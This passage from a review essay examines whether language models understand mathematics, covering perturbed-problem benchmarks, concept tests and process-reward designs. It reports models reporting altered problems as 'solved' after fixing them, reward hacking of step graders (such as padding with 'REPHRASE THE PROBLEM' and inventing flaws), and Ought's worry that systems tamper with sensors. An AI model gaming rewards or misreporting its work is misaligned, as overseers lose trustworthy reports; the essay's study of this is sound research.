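Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. Using a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others, they found a significant change in accuracy for only eight language models. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this difference removed the effect in four of the eight. Five of the eight showed no significant drop under any of four other prompt formats.

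A real drop in accuracy can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 templates. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the newer models tested on GSM-Symbolic also lost accuracy. Still, results on this test are weak evidence for or against understanding, because someone who understands percentages well will make more slips with a price of $8,347 than with $80, and someone who has only memorised the procedure can apply it to new numbers.

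### A small change that defeats the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares how models do on two kinds of altered problem. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote a simple and a hard variation of each, changing as few words as possible. The method for the original problem still solves the simple variation but fails on the hard one. Both variations have new answers, so a model can't succeed by repeating the original answer.

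In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three and ten groups of neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

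In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit consecutively, but then followed the original problem's solution and answered 1/12. It solved the altered problem in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its failures to this mistake.

The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
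|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 43.7 | 40.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The 16.49-point drop for o1-mini in the paper's abstract is the gap between its scores on the simple and hard versions. MetaMath, which was trained to imitate worked solutions, shows the clearest memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7% of their simple versions.

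For the other models, the drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because Huang and colleagues wrote those problems to require more advanced skills. A model could recognise that the old method no longer works and still fail to find a new one. The researchers therefore inspected 20 errors by hand, and estimate that o1-mini wrongly relied on the old problem in 40% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. If the first figure holds for all of o1-mini's errors, the old problem misled it on about one hard version in twelve, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the drop in accuracy suggests.

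Some of these errors involve sound mathematics. One hard version asked for only the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original had asked for all of them. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave other solutions as well. In the attempt that Huang and colleagues print, it answered with 10 and 13, which both satisfy the equation. The small model that Puduppully and colleagues trained made a similar mistake when it kept calculating quantities that only the original question needed.

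Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. For the large commercial models, this corrected 24% to 40% of the errors on hard versions but also caused new errors, equal in number to 18% to 40% of the original errors. Some answers would have changed anyway because a model's output varies between attempts. Even so, a correct worked solution can apparently lead a model to a wrong answer on a problem that only looks the same.

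Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on MATH-Perturb. *RIDE* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lower on a different set of altered problems, but the model that rewrote those problems was rewarded for making them harder, so some drop is unsurprising.

### Impossible problems and textbook shortcuts

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models, several of them current, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair consists of a solvable problem and a version with one fact changed so that it describes something physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower than before.

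The prompt allowed the answer "cannot solve" but didn't mention that a problem might be faulty. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Some older models rejected very few, even though they solved many ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected seven impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

Opus 4.8's results depended heavily on the wording of the options. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, the model rejected all 30 impossible problems, but it also solved fewer of the valid ones, 19 instead of 24. Its answers under the original wording therefore don't establish that it was following a routine without checking whether it applied. Results also varied widely between runs with the same prompt. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems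 in three early runs, then 12 in a later one.

A model can also notice a fault in a problem and still report the problem as solved. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 12 impossible problems between them in the first round. In all 12 replies the model mentioned the contradiction, and in 11 it solved a corrected problem and then reported the original as "solved". A pupil who did this would have understood the problem but misjudged what the teacher wanted.

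The study's method also resembles the search for bugs in children's subtraction. Yang and Wang worked out in advance what answers various textbook shortcuts would give, and used only problems where every main shortcut gets at least one quantity wrong by more than 10%. In one problem, a curved strip clamped at both ends snaps through when something pushes its middle. A common simplification gets the force needed right to within 0.3%, but gets the bending moment at the clamps wrong by 68%. A model using this shortcut would have passed a test of the force alone, just as a child with the Smaller-From-Larger bug can get every answer right on a worksheet without borrowing.

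Most wrong answers from the mid-ranking models matched one of these shortcuts. Those models evidently applied standard methods outside the conditions where they hold. This resembles a misconception, but to establish one, researchers would need to show that the same model repeats the same mistake across many problems, and to predict its next wrong answer. Most of the weakest models' errors matched no known shortcut.

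### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, judged whether examples fitted it, wrote examples of their own and edited examples to make them fit or not fit.

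The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed in 40% of attempts to write an example and 40% of attempts to edit one. It also misjudged about 28% of examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on this task so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

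Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such results undermine the use of human exams on models. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that nobody with one of these misunderstandings can answer entirely correctly. If a model can misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, it might pass the keystone and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

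Suppose a teacher has chosen a few subtraction problems that expose every known bug. A child who solves them all probably understands the procedure. But a learner with a bug that no child has ever had could also solve them, and the teacher would have no reason to suspect it.

The argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish that models differ from people this way. It tests understanding by asking for a single definition, which people can memorise without being able to apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring correct judgments of several examples. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further examples. More seriously, nobody gave the same tasks to people. The paper prints failures that look absurd, but without a human error rate we can't tell how unusual 28% or 40% is. Some of the labels are also debatable, since experts had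 to decide which psychological biases appeared in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

A second experiment helps distinguish misconceptions from inconsistency. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and later judged whether its own text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about 2% and o3-mini less than 2%. Yet R1 often failed to use concepts it had defined correctly. A learner who is consistently wrong, as Benny was, may have a stable misconception, while one who keeps changing its judgment probably has no fixed rule. R1's pattern is compatible with misconceptions, although it could also have failed for other reasons.

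### Proving by example

The function |x| disproves the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, because it is continuous but has a sharp corner at zero. Finding such a counterexample requires knowing how the two concepts differ. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterMATH, a test of this skill with 1,216 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. Models must decide whether each statement is true and justify their answer, ideally with an example.

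Li and colleagues argue that models learn to prove things mostly by seeing similar proofs in training. They compare this to drilling pupils, and think drilling alone doesn't teach pupils or models to understand concepts deeply. The table shows some of their results. The verdict score (macro F1) averages how well a model identifies true and false statements, out of 100. The last column shows the percentage of a model's examples that agree with the textbook's.

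| Model | Verdict score | Solutions that use examples | Examples that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60.1 | 55.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 41.8 | 76.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.3 | 74.2% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 32.2 | 65.9% | 18.9% |
| WizardMath-70B | 24.2 | 52.9% | 6.3% |

The open models' verdict scores are suspiciously low. If 60% of the statements were true, tossing a coin would score about 49 and always answering "true" would score about 38. A model that scores 24 probably failed to give a readable verdict in many cases or kept giving the less common one, so its score is poor evidence of how well it understands the concepts.

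The figures for examples are more informative, but they depend on GPT-4o's judgment of whether an example follows the same approach as the textbook's. GPT-4o agreed with people 93.5% of the time on a sample of 100 cases. However, a concept usually has many valid counterexamples, so an original one may not match the textbook's. The step reward based on reference solutions has the same fault when a model takes a different approach from the reference.

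Li and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,025 proofs that use examples. Its verdict score rose from 38.3 to 39.7, but a hint to use examples had raised the score to 39.4 without this training. Accuracy on MATH rose from 80.5% to 87.9%, a surprisingly large gain from so little training. These results suggest at most that the choice of proofs matters. They don't show that imitating worked proofs is useless, since this training also consisted of imitating worked proofs.

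### Advanced problems and their prerequisites

All these tests examine one problem or concept at a time. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used knowledge space theory to look for a pattern across thousands of problems. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced the theory in 1985. It represents a subject as a set of concepts, some of which are prerequisites for others. A learner's knowledge is coherent if it includes the prerequisites of everything the learner has mastered. For example, someone who can find the coat's original price should also be able to take 25% off a price and add 10% tax.

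Cui and colleagues used 4,118 questions that 18,066 students had worked on. They used a language model to match the questions to concepts in New York State's mathematics standards, and took the prerequisites from the same standards. They then calculated, for each question a student or model answered correctly, the share of its prerequisite questions that the same student or model had also answered correctly.

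| Learner | Questions answered correctly | Average share of prerequisites solved | Correct answers with every prerequisite solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 94.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 83.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 61.8% | 12.7% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented and that the models may not be reasoning in the full sense. The last column may support this less strongly than it seems to, because it is a strict measure. A question has about 16 prerequisites on average. A model that answered each correctly 92.5% of the time, with random errors, would get all 16 right only 29% of the time. Occasional slips could therefore explain much of Qwen's result.

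By the same calculation, students who get 80% of questions right would get 16 in a row right only about 3% of the time, far below their reported 72.7%. Skipped questions may explain the gap, because students attempt only some of the questions and the main text doesn't give the rule for counting the rest. If skipped questions are left out, the students had far fewer prerequisites to get right than the models did. The share of questions with every prerequisite solved is higher when there are fewer prerequisites. In a smaller set of questions whose concept labels people had checked, with about eight prerequisites each, it rose to 81.6% for students and 55.7% for Qwen.

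Cui and colleagues also tested whether stronger learners correctly answer every question that weaker ones do. Three groups of students fitted this pattern almost perfectly, but models did not. This comparison also favours the students, because a group got credit for a question if more than half its members answered it correctly. Individual slips therefore largely cancelled out, whereas each model was scored only on its own answers.

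In another experiment, each prompt included three solved examples before the question. Examples of prerequisites raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, less than examples that resembled the question did. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pattern matching, but the result is ambiguous because a model that could already handle the prerequisites would also gain little from examples of them.

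The approach is still a useful addition to the other tests. A step grader scores one trace, so it can't detect that the model fails a simpler problem elsewhere. Researchers could make the comparison fair by giving models and students the same questions and letting the models try each one several times.

### A proof that nobody had written

The tests so far suggest that models sometimes follow routines, but in 2026 a model produced mathematics that it can't have copied. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the best arrangement he found, a grid with carefully chosen spacing. This grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. That number grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially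 better.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. For large enough n, these arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any chosen margin. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The disproof is a major counterexample that no textbook contained. The model also couldn't have found it by following expert opinion, because most experts had believed the conjecture. It must have combined known ideas to solve a new problem, which reasonably counts as far transfer. This makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat practised solutions.

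But one success doesn't show how reliable the model is. OpenAI could announce the attempt that worked, while every failure counts in a test with altered problems. A model might produce an original proof and still sometimes miss a change to a familiar problem and answer the old version.

The proof also doesn't show which rewards made it possible. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics. In Smithsonian magazine, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, complains that OpenAI kept secret its methods, its staff's prompts, the training data and the computing power it used. OpenAI may have rewarded the model for steps, whole proofs, answers or some mixture, so crediting the result to any one of these is a guess.

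### What the results can be credited to

The smaller open models are a little more informative because some started from the same base model and then received different training. The table lists four such pairs, with scores in the same order as the model names.

| Models | Main known difference | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B and WizardMath-7B | Imitation only; step grader also used | CounterMATH examples that match | 0.4% and 6.4% |
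| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Conventional rewards; a score for every token | CounterMATH examples that match | 30.2% and 28.5% |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Imitation only; rewards also used | Hard versions in MATH-Perturb | 17.2% and 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | General training; much heavier use of answer rewards | Failed edits in the Potemkin test | 36% and 52% |

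Only the first pair favours step rewards. WizardMath's developers also trained it on different problems, which could explain its lead. Mathstral, another model built on Mistral-7B, scored 7.5%, and its developers have published little about its training. Eurus's per-token scores came from a grader trained on final answers, so they were closer to an answer reward spread over the solution.

R1's results also depend on the task. It failed more edits than V3 but misjudged fewer examples (24% against 29%) and contradicted itself less. R1's training mainly rewarded mathematics, code and other checkable work, so its handling of rhymes and psychological biases shows distant transfer at best.

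These comparisons therefore can't establish whether step rewards help or harm understanding. However, training with rewards doesn't reliably remove the habit of applying an old method, since o1-mini had undergone such training and still did so. Models trained with rewards can also go beyond the solutions they practised, since one produced the unit distance proof.

Researchers who train matched models could learn much more from these tests by combining two of their features. MATH-Perturb's simple versions show whether a model has learned the original method, and Yang and Wang's precalculated shortcuts identify which wrong method it used instead. On a changed jacket problem, for instance, researchers could calculate beforehand that adding the percentages gives $42.50 for the boots, then count how often each model gives that answer.

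## Rewarding steps for progress, reuse and self-checking

After training, altered problems and precalculated shortcuts can show whether a model has learned a rote routine. It would be better not to teach the routine, but most step rewards rise when a step resembles a correct one, so a model can earn them by learning what correct steps look like. Some designs instead reward a step for making progress toward the solution, a reasoning trace for being useful to another model, or a model for judging its own work accurately. Others use a program to check each step against written rules, which suits tasks where the goal is to follow a procedure.

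### Progress towards the answer

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that the reward for a step should be the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. A second model, the judge, completes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The reward is the judge's success rate from after the step minus its success rate from before. Setlur and colleagues trained a step grader to predict this difference, so the judge didn't have to run during the main training.

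Here are some invented figures for the coat that costs $99 after a 25% cut and 10% tax:

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coat costs $99 after the cut and the tax." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "99 ÷ 1.10 = 90, so the reduced price is $90." | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| "Add 25% to undo the cut, which gives $112.50." | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The opening line is true but gets no reward because it only repeats the problem. By contrast, the labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) rate a correct but redundant step as "OK". The progress rewards in a trace add up to the final chance of success minus the initial chance, so padding can't raise the total. A model also can't raise it by deliberately making an error and then fixing it, because the error lowers the total by as much as the fix raises it.

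When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step for the chance of solving the problem after it, instead of for how much the step changed that chance, their models learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong judge might solve a problem 90% of the time with or without this line. The line would then get a reward of 0.9 based on the chance of success, but zero based on the change. After writing the line, one of these models wrote the correct formula for choosing a committee of four from 25 people, but gave the answer as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

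The progress reward adds nothing if the judge is the model in training, because standard training on answers already gives steps this kind of credit. A judge also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones if it is too weak to solve the problem from any point, or so strong that it solves it from every point.

Suppose the model in training would succeed 5% of the time after one step and 20% of the time after another. A judge that gets four attempts and needs only one to work would succeed 19% and 59% of the time, a much wider gap. With 100 attempts, it would succeed more than 99% of the time after either step. When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, a judge with four attempts did better than one with two or 32.

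They then trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on the MATH collection, adding the progress reward to an answer reward. Both models scored more than 7 percentage points higher than models rewarded only for answers, and matched those models with about a sixth as much training. Both also solved more of the problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

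The test problems also came from MATH, so the experiment didn't test far transfer. Nor did it test whether the steps were true, which the reward doesn't measure. Setlur and colleagues expect that a model may sometimes need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. A lucky guess that leads to the right answer counts as progress, so this is still a reward for answers, like other rewards based on forecasts.

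Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) later made the link between step rewards and the answer explicit. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, they trained a grader to estimate h, the chance that a step makes the first fatal mistake, given that the earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is log(1 − h). If two steps have risks of 10% and 20%, their rewards add up to log(0.9 × 0.8), the logarithm of a 72% chance that the solution is still sound. Restating the problem carries almost no risk, so it again earns about zero. The paper reports that this grader resisted reward hacking better than the others tested, and that training on it matched training on checked answers.

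### Reasoning that another model can finish

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward a trace if another model can make use of it. They cut the trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and give the first part to a smaller model, which tries to finish the solution. The main experiment used this formula:

reward = 0.1 × answer + 1 × reuse + a small reward for correct format

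"Answer" is 1 if the model's own answer is right, and "reuse" is 1 if the smaller model's answer is right. The reward applies to the whole trace, so it doesn't identify which step was useful. But it discourages a model from starting badly and fixing the solution in the last few lines, because the smaller model may receive the bad start without the fix.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 of the harder MATH problems and used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to finish the traces. The table compares the trained model with the same model rewarded for answers only. "Majority" means the most common answer among 64 attempts, or 16 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

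| Test | One attempt, answer reward | One attempt, reuse reward added | Majority, answer reward | Majority, reuse reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| GPQA | 33.0% | 34.8% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The gain on MATH-500 with 64 attempts is 2.0 points. The abstract gives it as 3.6, which is the gain with 16 attempts. The two competition sets are small, so the gain of 5.8 points on AMC amounts to about two problems out of 40.

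Even so, this is one of the few experiments on rewards for reasoning that tested whether the gains transferred to other problem sets. The model with the reuse reward reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 training updates, whereas the one rewarded only for answers needed 100. The tutoring research predicts this faster learning, and also that models that do equally well on familiar problems will differ little on new material. These two models finished less than a point apart on MATH-500, but the gap was 2.6 points on GSM8K, 3.2 on AIME and 1.8 on GPQA. This is only mild evidence against the second prediction, because the differences are small and none of the tests altered a problem so that the practised method would fail.

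A larger concern is that the reward may not distinguish sound structure from text that merely reveals the answer. Suppose a trace for the coat problem stops at "99 ÷ 1.10 = 90, the price before tax". The smaller model has a useful result but must still work out that $90 is three quarters of the original price. Suppose another trace opens with "The answer is probably $120, so let me check". This trace can earn the full reward just as the first can, because the smaller model can copy the answer wherever the trace is cut off.

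*Beyond Correctness* reports no check for traces that reveal the answer before they are cut off. This could happen often, since some cuts come as late as 90% of the way through. The trained model's traces were also more useful than the others when the smaller model saw only the first 10% to 30%, but either better planning or stating the answer early would produce this result. The same ambiguity affects Yu and colleagues' reward for traces from which another model can work out the answer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing a number in the question so that the answer changes, then asking the second model to follow the same plan. The trace would then help only if its plan was useful, because any answer it revealed would be wrong.

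The results also depend on which model finishes the trace. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced the Qwen one, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 74.0%, below the 76.2% from answer rewards alone, and the advantage in majority votes disappeared. Llama may have been worse at the mathematics, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worked well, so the reward may partly favour phrasing that suits close relatives of the model in training. Reasoning with a sound structure should help a wider range of models finish the trace.

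A Llama model trained with a smaller Llama as the finisher reached 45.0% accuracy with one attempt, compared with 50.0% for answer rewards, but its majority-vote accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 59.8%. The reuse reward seems to improve consistency across attempts more reliably than it improves each attempt.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a grader for whole proofs, a second grader to check the first one's criticisms, and a prover that must also judge its own work. Proofs often have no final number to compare with an answer key, so the reward has to depend on the argument.

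The proof grader lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its training reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore also rated its criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a second model to grade the criticisms. They then multiplied the proof grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores, though these quality figures came from the same second model.

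Checking criticisms this way catches invented faults but not missed ones. Missed faults may be the more serious problem, since Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting sound ones, which mainly slows a model's search for solutions. Shao and colleagues reduced the number of missed faults by having the grader examine each new proof many times. If the grader has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle gap in each reading, and the readings are independent, it has only about a 0.1% chance of missing the gap 64 times in a row. More readings don't help if the grader can never detect the gap.

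When the prover wrote and graded a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. The new reward therefore weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the total reward if the written self-assessment otherwise gets full marks.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
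|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets more reward for admitting that its proof has failed than for claiming that it works, but it gets the most for finding and fixing the fault before finishing. The reward depends only on the final proof and the verdict on it, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. This avoids the main danger of rewarding a model for each correction.

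With a great deal of computing power, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked its proofs. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

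A smaller test is more relevant to self-checking. The prover worked on problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad and could revise each proof up to seven times using its own criticisms. The proofs improved substantially with more revisions. When the prover chose the best proof from 32 separate attempts, its choice was also much better than the average proof. DeepSeek's own grader scored this test, so the results are more direct evidence that the proofs satisfied that grader than that they were mathematically sound.

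The tutoring research implies that practice at finding and fixing errors should help a model with unfamiliar problems. DeepSeekMath-V2's success is consistent with this, since olympiad problems require more than applying a familiar method to new numbers. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a matching prover without the self-assessment reward. Each prover also started from a model that had just trained as a grader, which may have helped it as much as the reward did. They tested only competition mathematics, so it is unclear whether the habit of checking carries over to other subjects.

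### When following the procedure is the goal

Some tasks need a model that follows the same steps every time. Medical reviewers who combine the results of many trials must first judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its result, which they call its risk of bias. Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, uses a tool with fixed questions and rules for turning the answers into a rating. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* describes reviewers who skipped questions or ignored the rules. Readers couldn't see how these reviewers had reached their ratings, which were often too harsh or too lenient.

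Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a model to follow rules of this kind. For the way a trial assigned patients to treatments, their version asks these questions in order and stops at the first answer that settles the rating:

| Question | Answer that settles the rating | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report describe the method? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method random? | No | High |
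| Could someone have predicted the sequence? | Yes | Moderate |
| Do the groups probably differ at the start? | Yes | High |
| | None of the above | Low |

For example, if a trial assigned patients by date of birth, its report describes a method, but the method isn't random, so the risk of bias is high. A program gives the model credit for taking each step in the right order, for answering each question correctly and for the final rating. A model that guesses "high" without working through the questions gets credit only for the rating.

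Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several versions of the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings in three collections of trials.

| Reward | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.9 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| Final rating only | 81.5 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| Final rating and rule-checked steps | 87.9 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
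| Final rating and steps scored by a language model | 78.2 | – | – |
| Rule-checked steps only | 40.2 | – | – |

Adding rule-checked steps helped most on CochraneForest, the collection most like the main training data. The gain was 3.9 points on the reviews from outside Cochrane, which are the best test of transfer. This is near transfer, because the trials were new but came with the same questions and rules. The paper's text describes steps scored by a language model as a substantial improvement over rewarding the rating alone, but its figures show the opposite.

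The poor result for steps alone is surprising, because correct answers to the questions determine the rating. One explanation is that the model was never rewarded for applying the rule at the end. When a model was trained with the full reward, 89.5% of its ratings followed from its own answers. Pronesti and colleagues don't report this figure for the model rewarded only for steps, so the explanation remains a guess. A simple remedy would be to have a program calculate the rating from the model's answers.

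The program also can't check whether an answer describes the trial correctly, because it only compares the answer with a label that a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote after seeing the correct rating. Two students checked 20 of the labelled examples and found 96.7% of the answers correct. This is reassuring, but a sample that small could miss a systematic error.

### Cases outside the rules

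The trained model must choose from a fixed list of answers. It has to call a sequence "predictable" or "unpredictable", and in an example from Pronesti and colleagues, the program marks "unclear" as wrong, even though a trial's report may not contain enough information to decide. Cochrane's current tool allows for this by letting reviewers answer "probably yes", "probably no" or "no information", as the review plan in *Comparative effectiveness of adjunct non-pharmacological interventions on maternal and neonatal outcomes* shows.

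Reviewers can also overrule the procedure. Under the same plan, two people independently assess each trial, check the rating the rules produce and change it if necessary, and a third person settles disagreements. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias* asks assessors to explain every judgment in writing because these judgments "inevitably involve subjectivity". Pronesti and colleagues' reward does not account for any of this, since it does not depend on the explanation the model writes for each answer.

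Suppose a trial has a proper random list, but for one month a clinic runs out of the drug and gives everyone a placebo. The four answers could still lead to a rating of low risk. A reviewer who understands the purpose of randomisation would see that the list did not determine who got the drug that month. Training that rewards only the listed answers gives a model no credit for mentioning this problem, and a model that answered "unclear" because of it would lose credit.

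A program can instead give a step neither a reward nor a penalty when it finds nothing to check, as in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026). This is fairer than a penalty, but it may still discourage unusual work. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so an attempt the program can't check scores lower than equally good attempts whose steps it can check.

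*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) used a program to check calculations and a trained step grader to make the remaining judgments. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, this raised the score for finding errors from 62.1 to 69.8. The program can apply strict rules to arithmetic, where they cover every case, while the grader assesses whether an unfamiliar method makes sense.

### What a model can still imitate

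DeepSeek's reward for self-assessment discourages imitation the most. A model that imitates a careful checker but always approves its own proof loses the 0.24 for self-assessment whenever the grader rejects the proof. To avoid that loss, it has to learn something about which proofs fail, although it can still miss the same errors as the grader. Progress rewards discourage filler, but a model can still imitate any shortcut that reaches the answer.

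The reuse reward mostly shifts the model from imitating solutions that look correct to imitating text that helps a particular second model. Rule checking directly rewards imitating a procedure, which is appropriate for routine ratings of medical trials as long as a person handles the exceptions.

Some developers reward good reasoning only when the result is also right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method for code, Posterior GRPO, which requires the final program to be correct. A model then can't be rewarded for impressive reasoning that produces a wrong program. But it also gets no credit for a sound start on a problem it can't yet solve, which is where VeriGate found step scores useful.

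None of these rewards can correct a misconception that works on every training problem, such as adding the percentages when every shop taxes the full price. That shortcut raises the chance of success, gives another model a useful start, and satisfies both a careful grader and a rule written for those shops.

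## Teaching reasons or correct cases in alignment training

A shortcut that works on every training problem is most worrying in alignment training, where developers try to make a model behave as they intend. A model can behave well in every training example and still do harm in a situation the examples didn't cover. Some researchers favour step rewards because they expect these rewards to reduce that danger.

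### The safety argument for step rewards

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Ought, an organisation that works on AI tools for reasoning, argues that developers who reward results need a way to measure them, and that no measure fully distinguishes what is good from what seems good. A capable enough system will eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easiest way to raise its score. Ought would instead judge each piece of work by whether it is the right thing to do.

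One of its examples is a system that advises on business decisions. Developers could train it on whichever decisions earned the most money, or on decisions that looked good to a human supervisor beforehand. A system trained on earnings might learn that fraud is profitable, while one trained on the supervisor's judgment gets no credit for fraud unless the supervisor approves it in advance. Training on the supervisor's judgment also suits tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades.

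Ought calls this "safety by construction", which overstates its safety if a learned grader does the supervising. A supervisor's approval is also a measure that models can exploit, and they have learned to exploit step graders. Ought's proposal is broader than step rewards. It would divide long tasks into short ones that people understand, and limit the computation that people can't inspect. A step reward scores the steps a model writes but doesn't limit what it computes between them.

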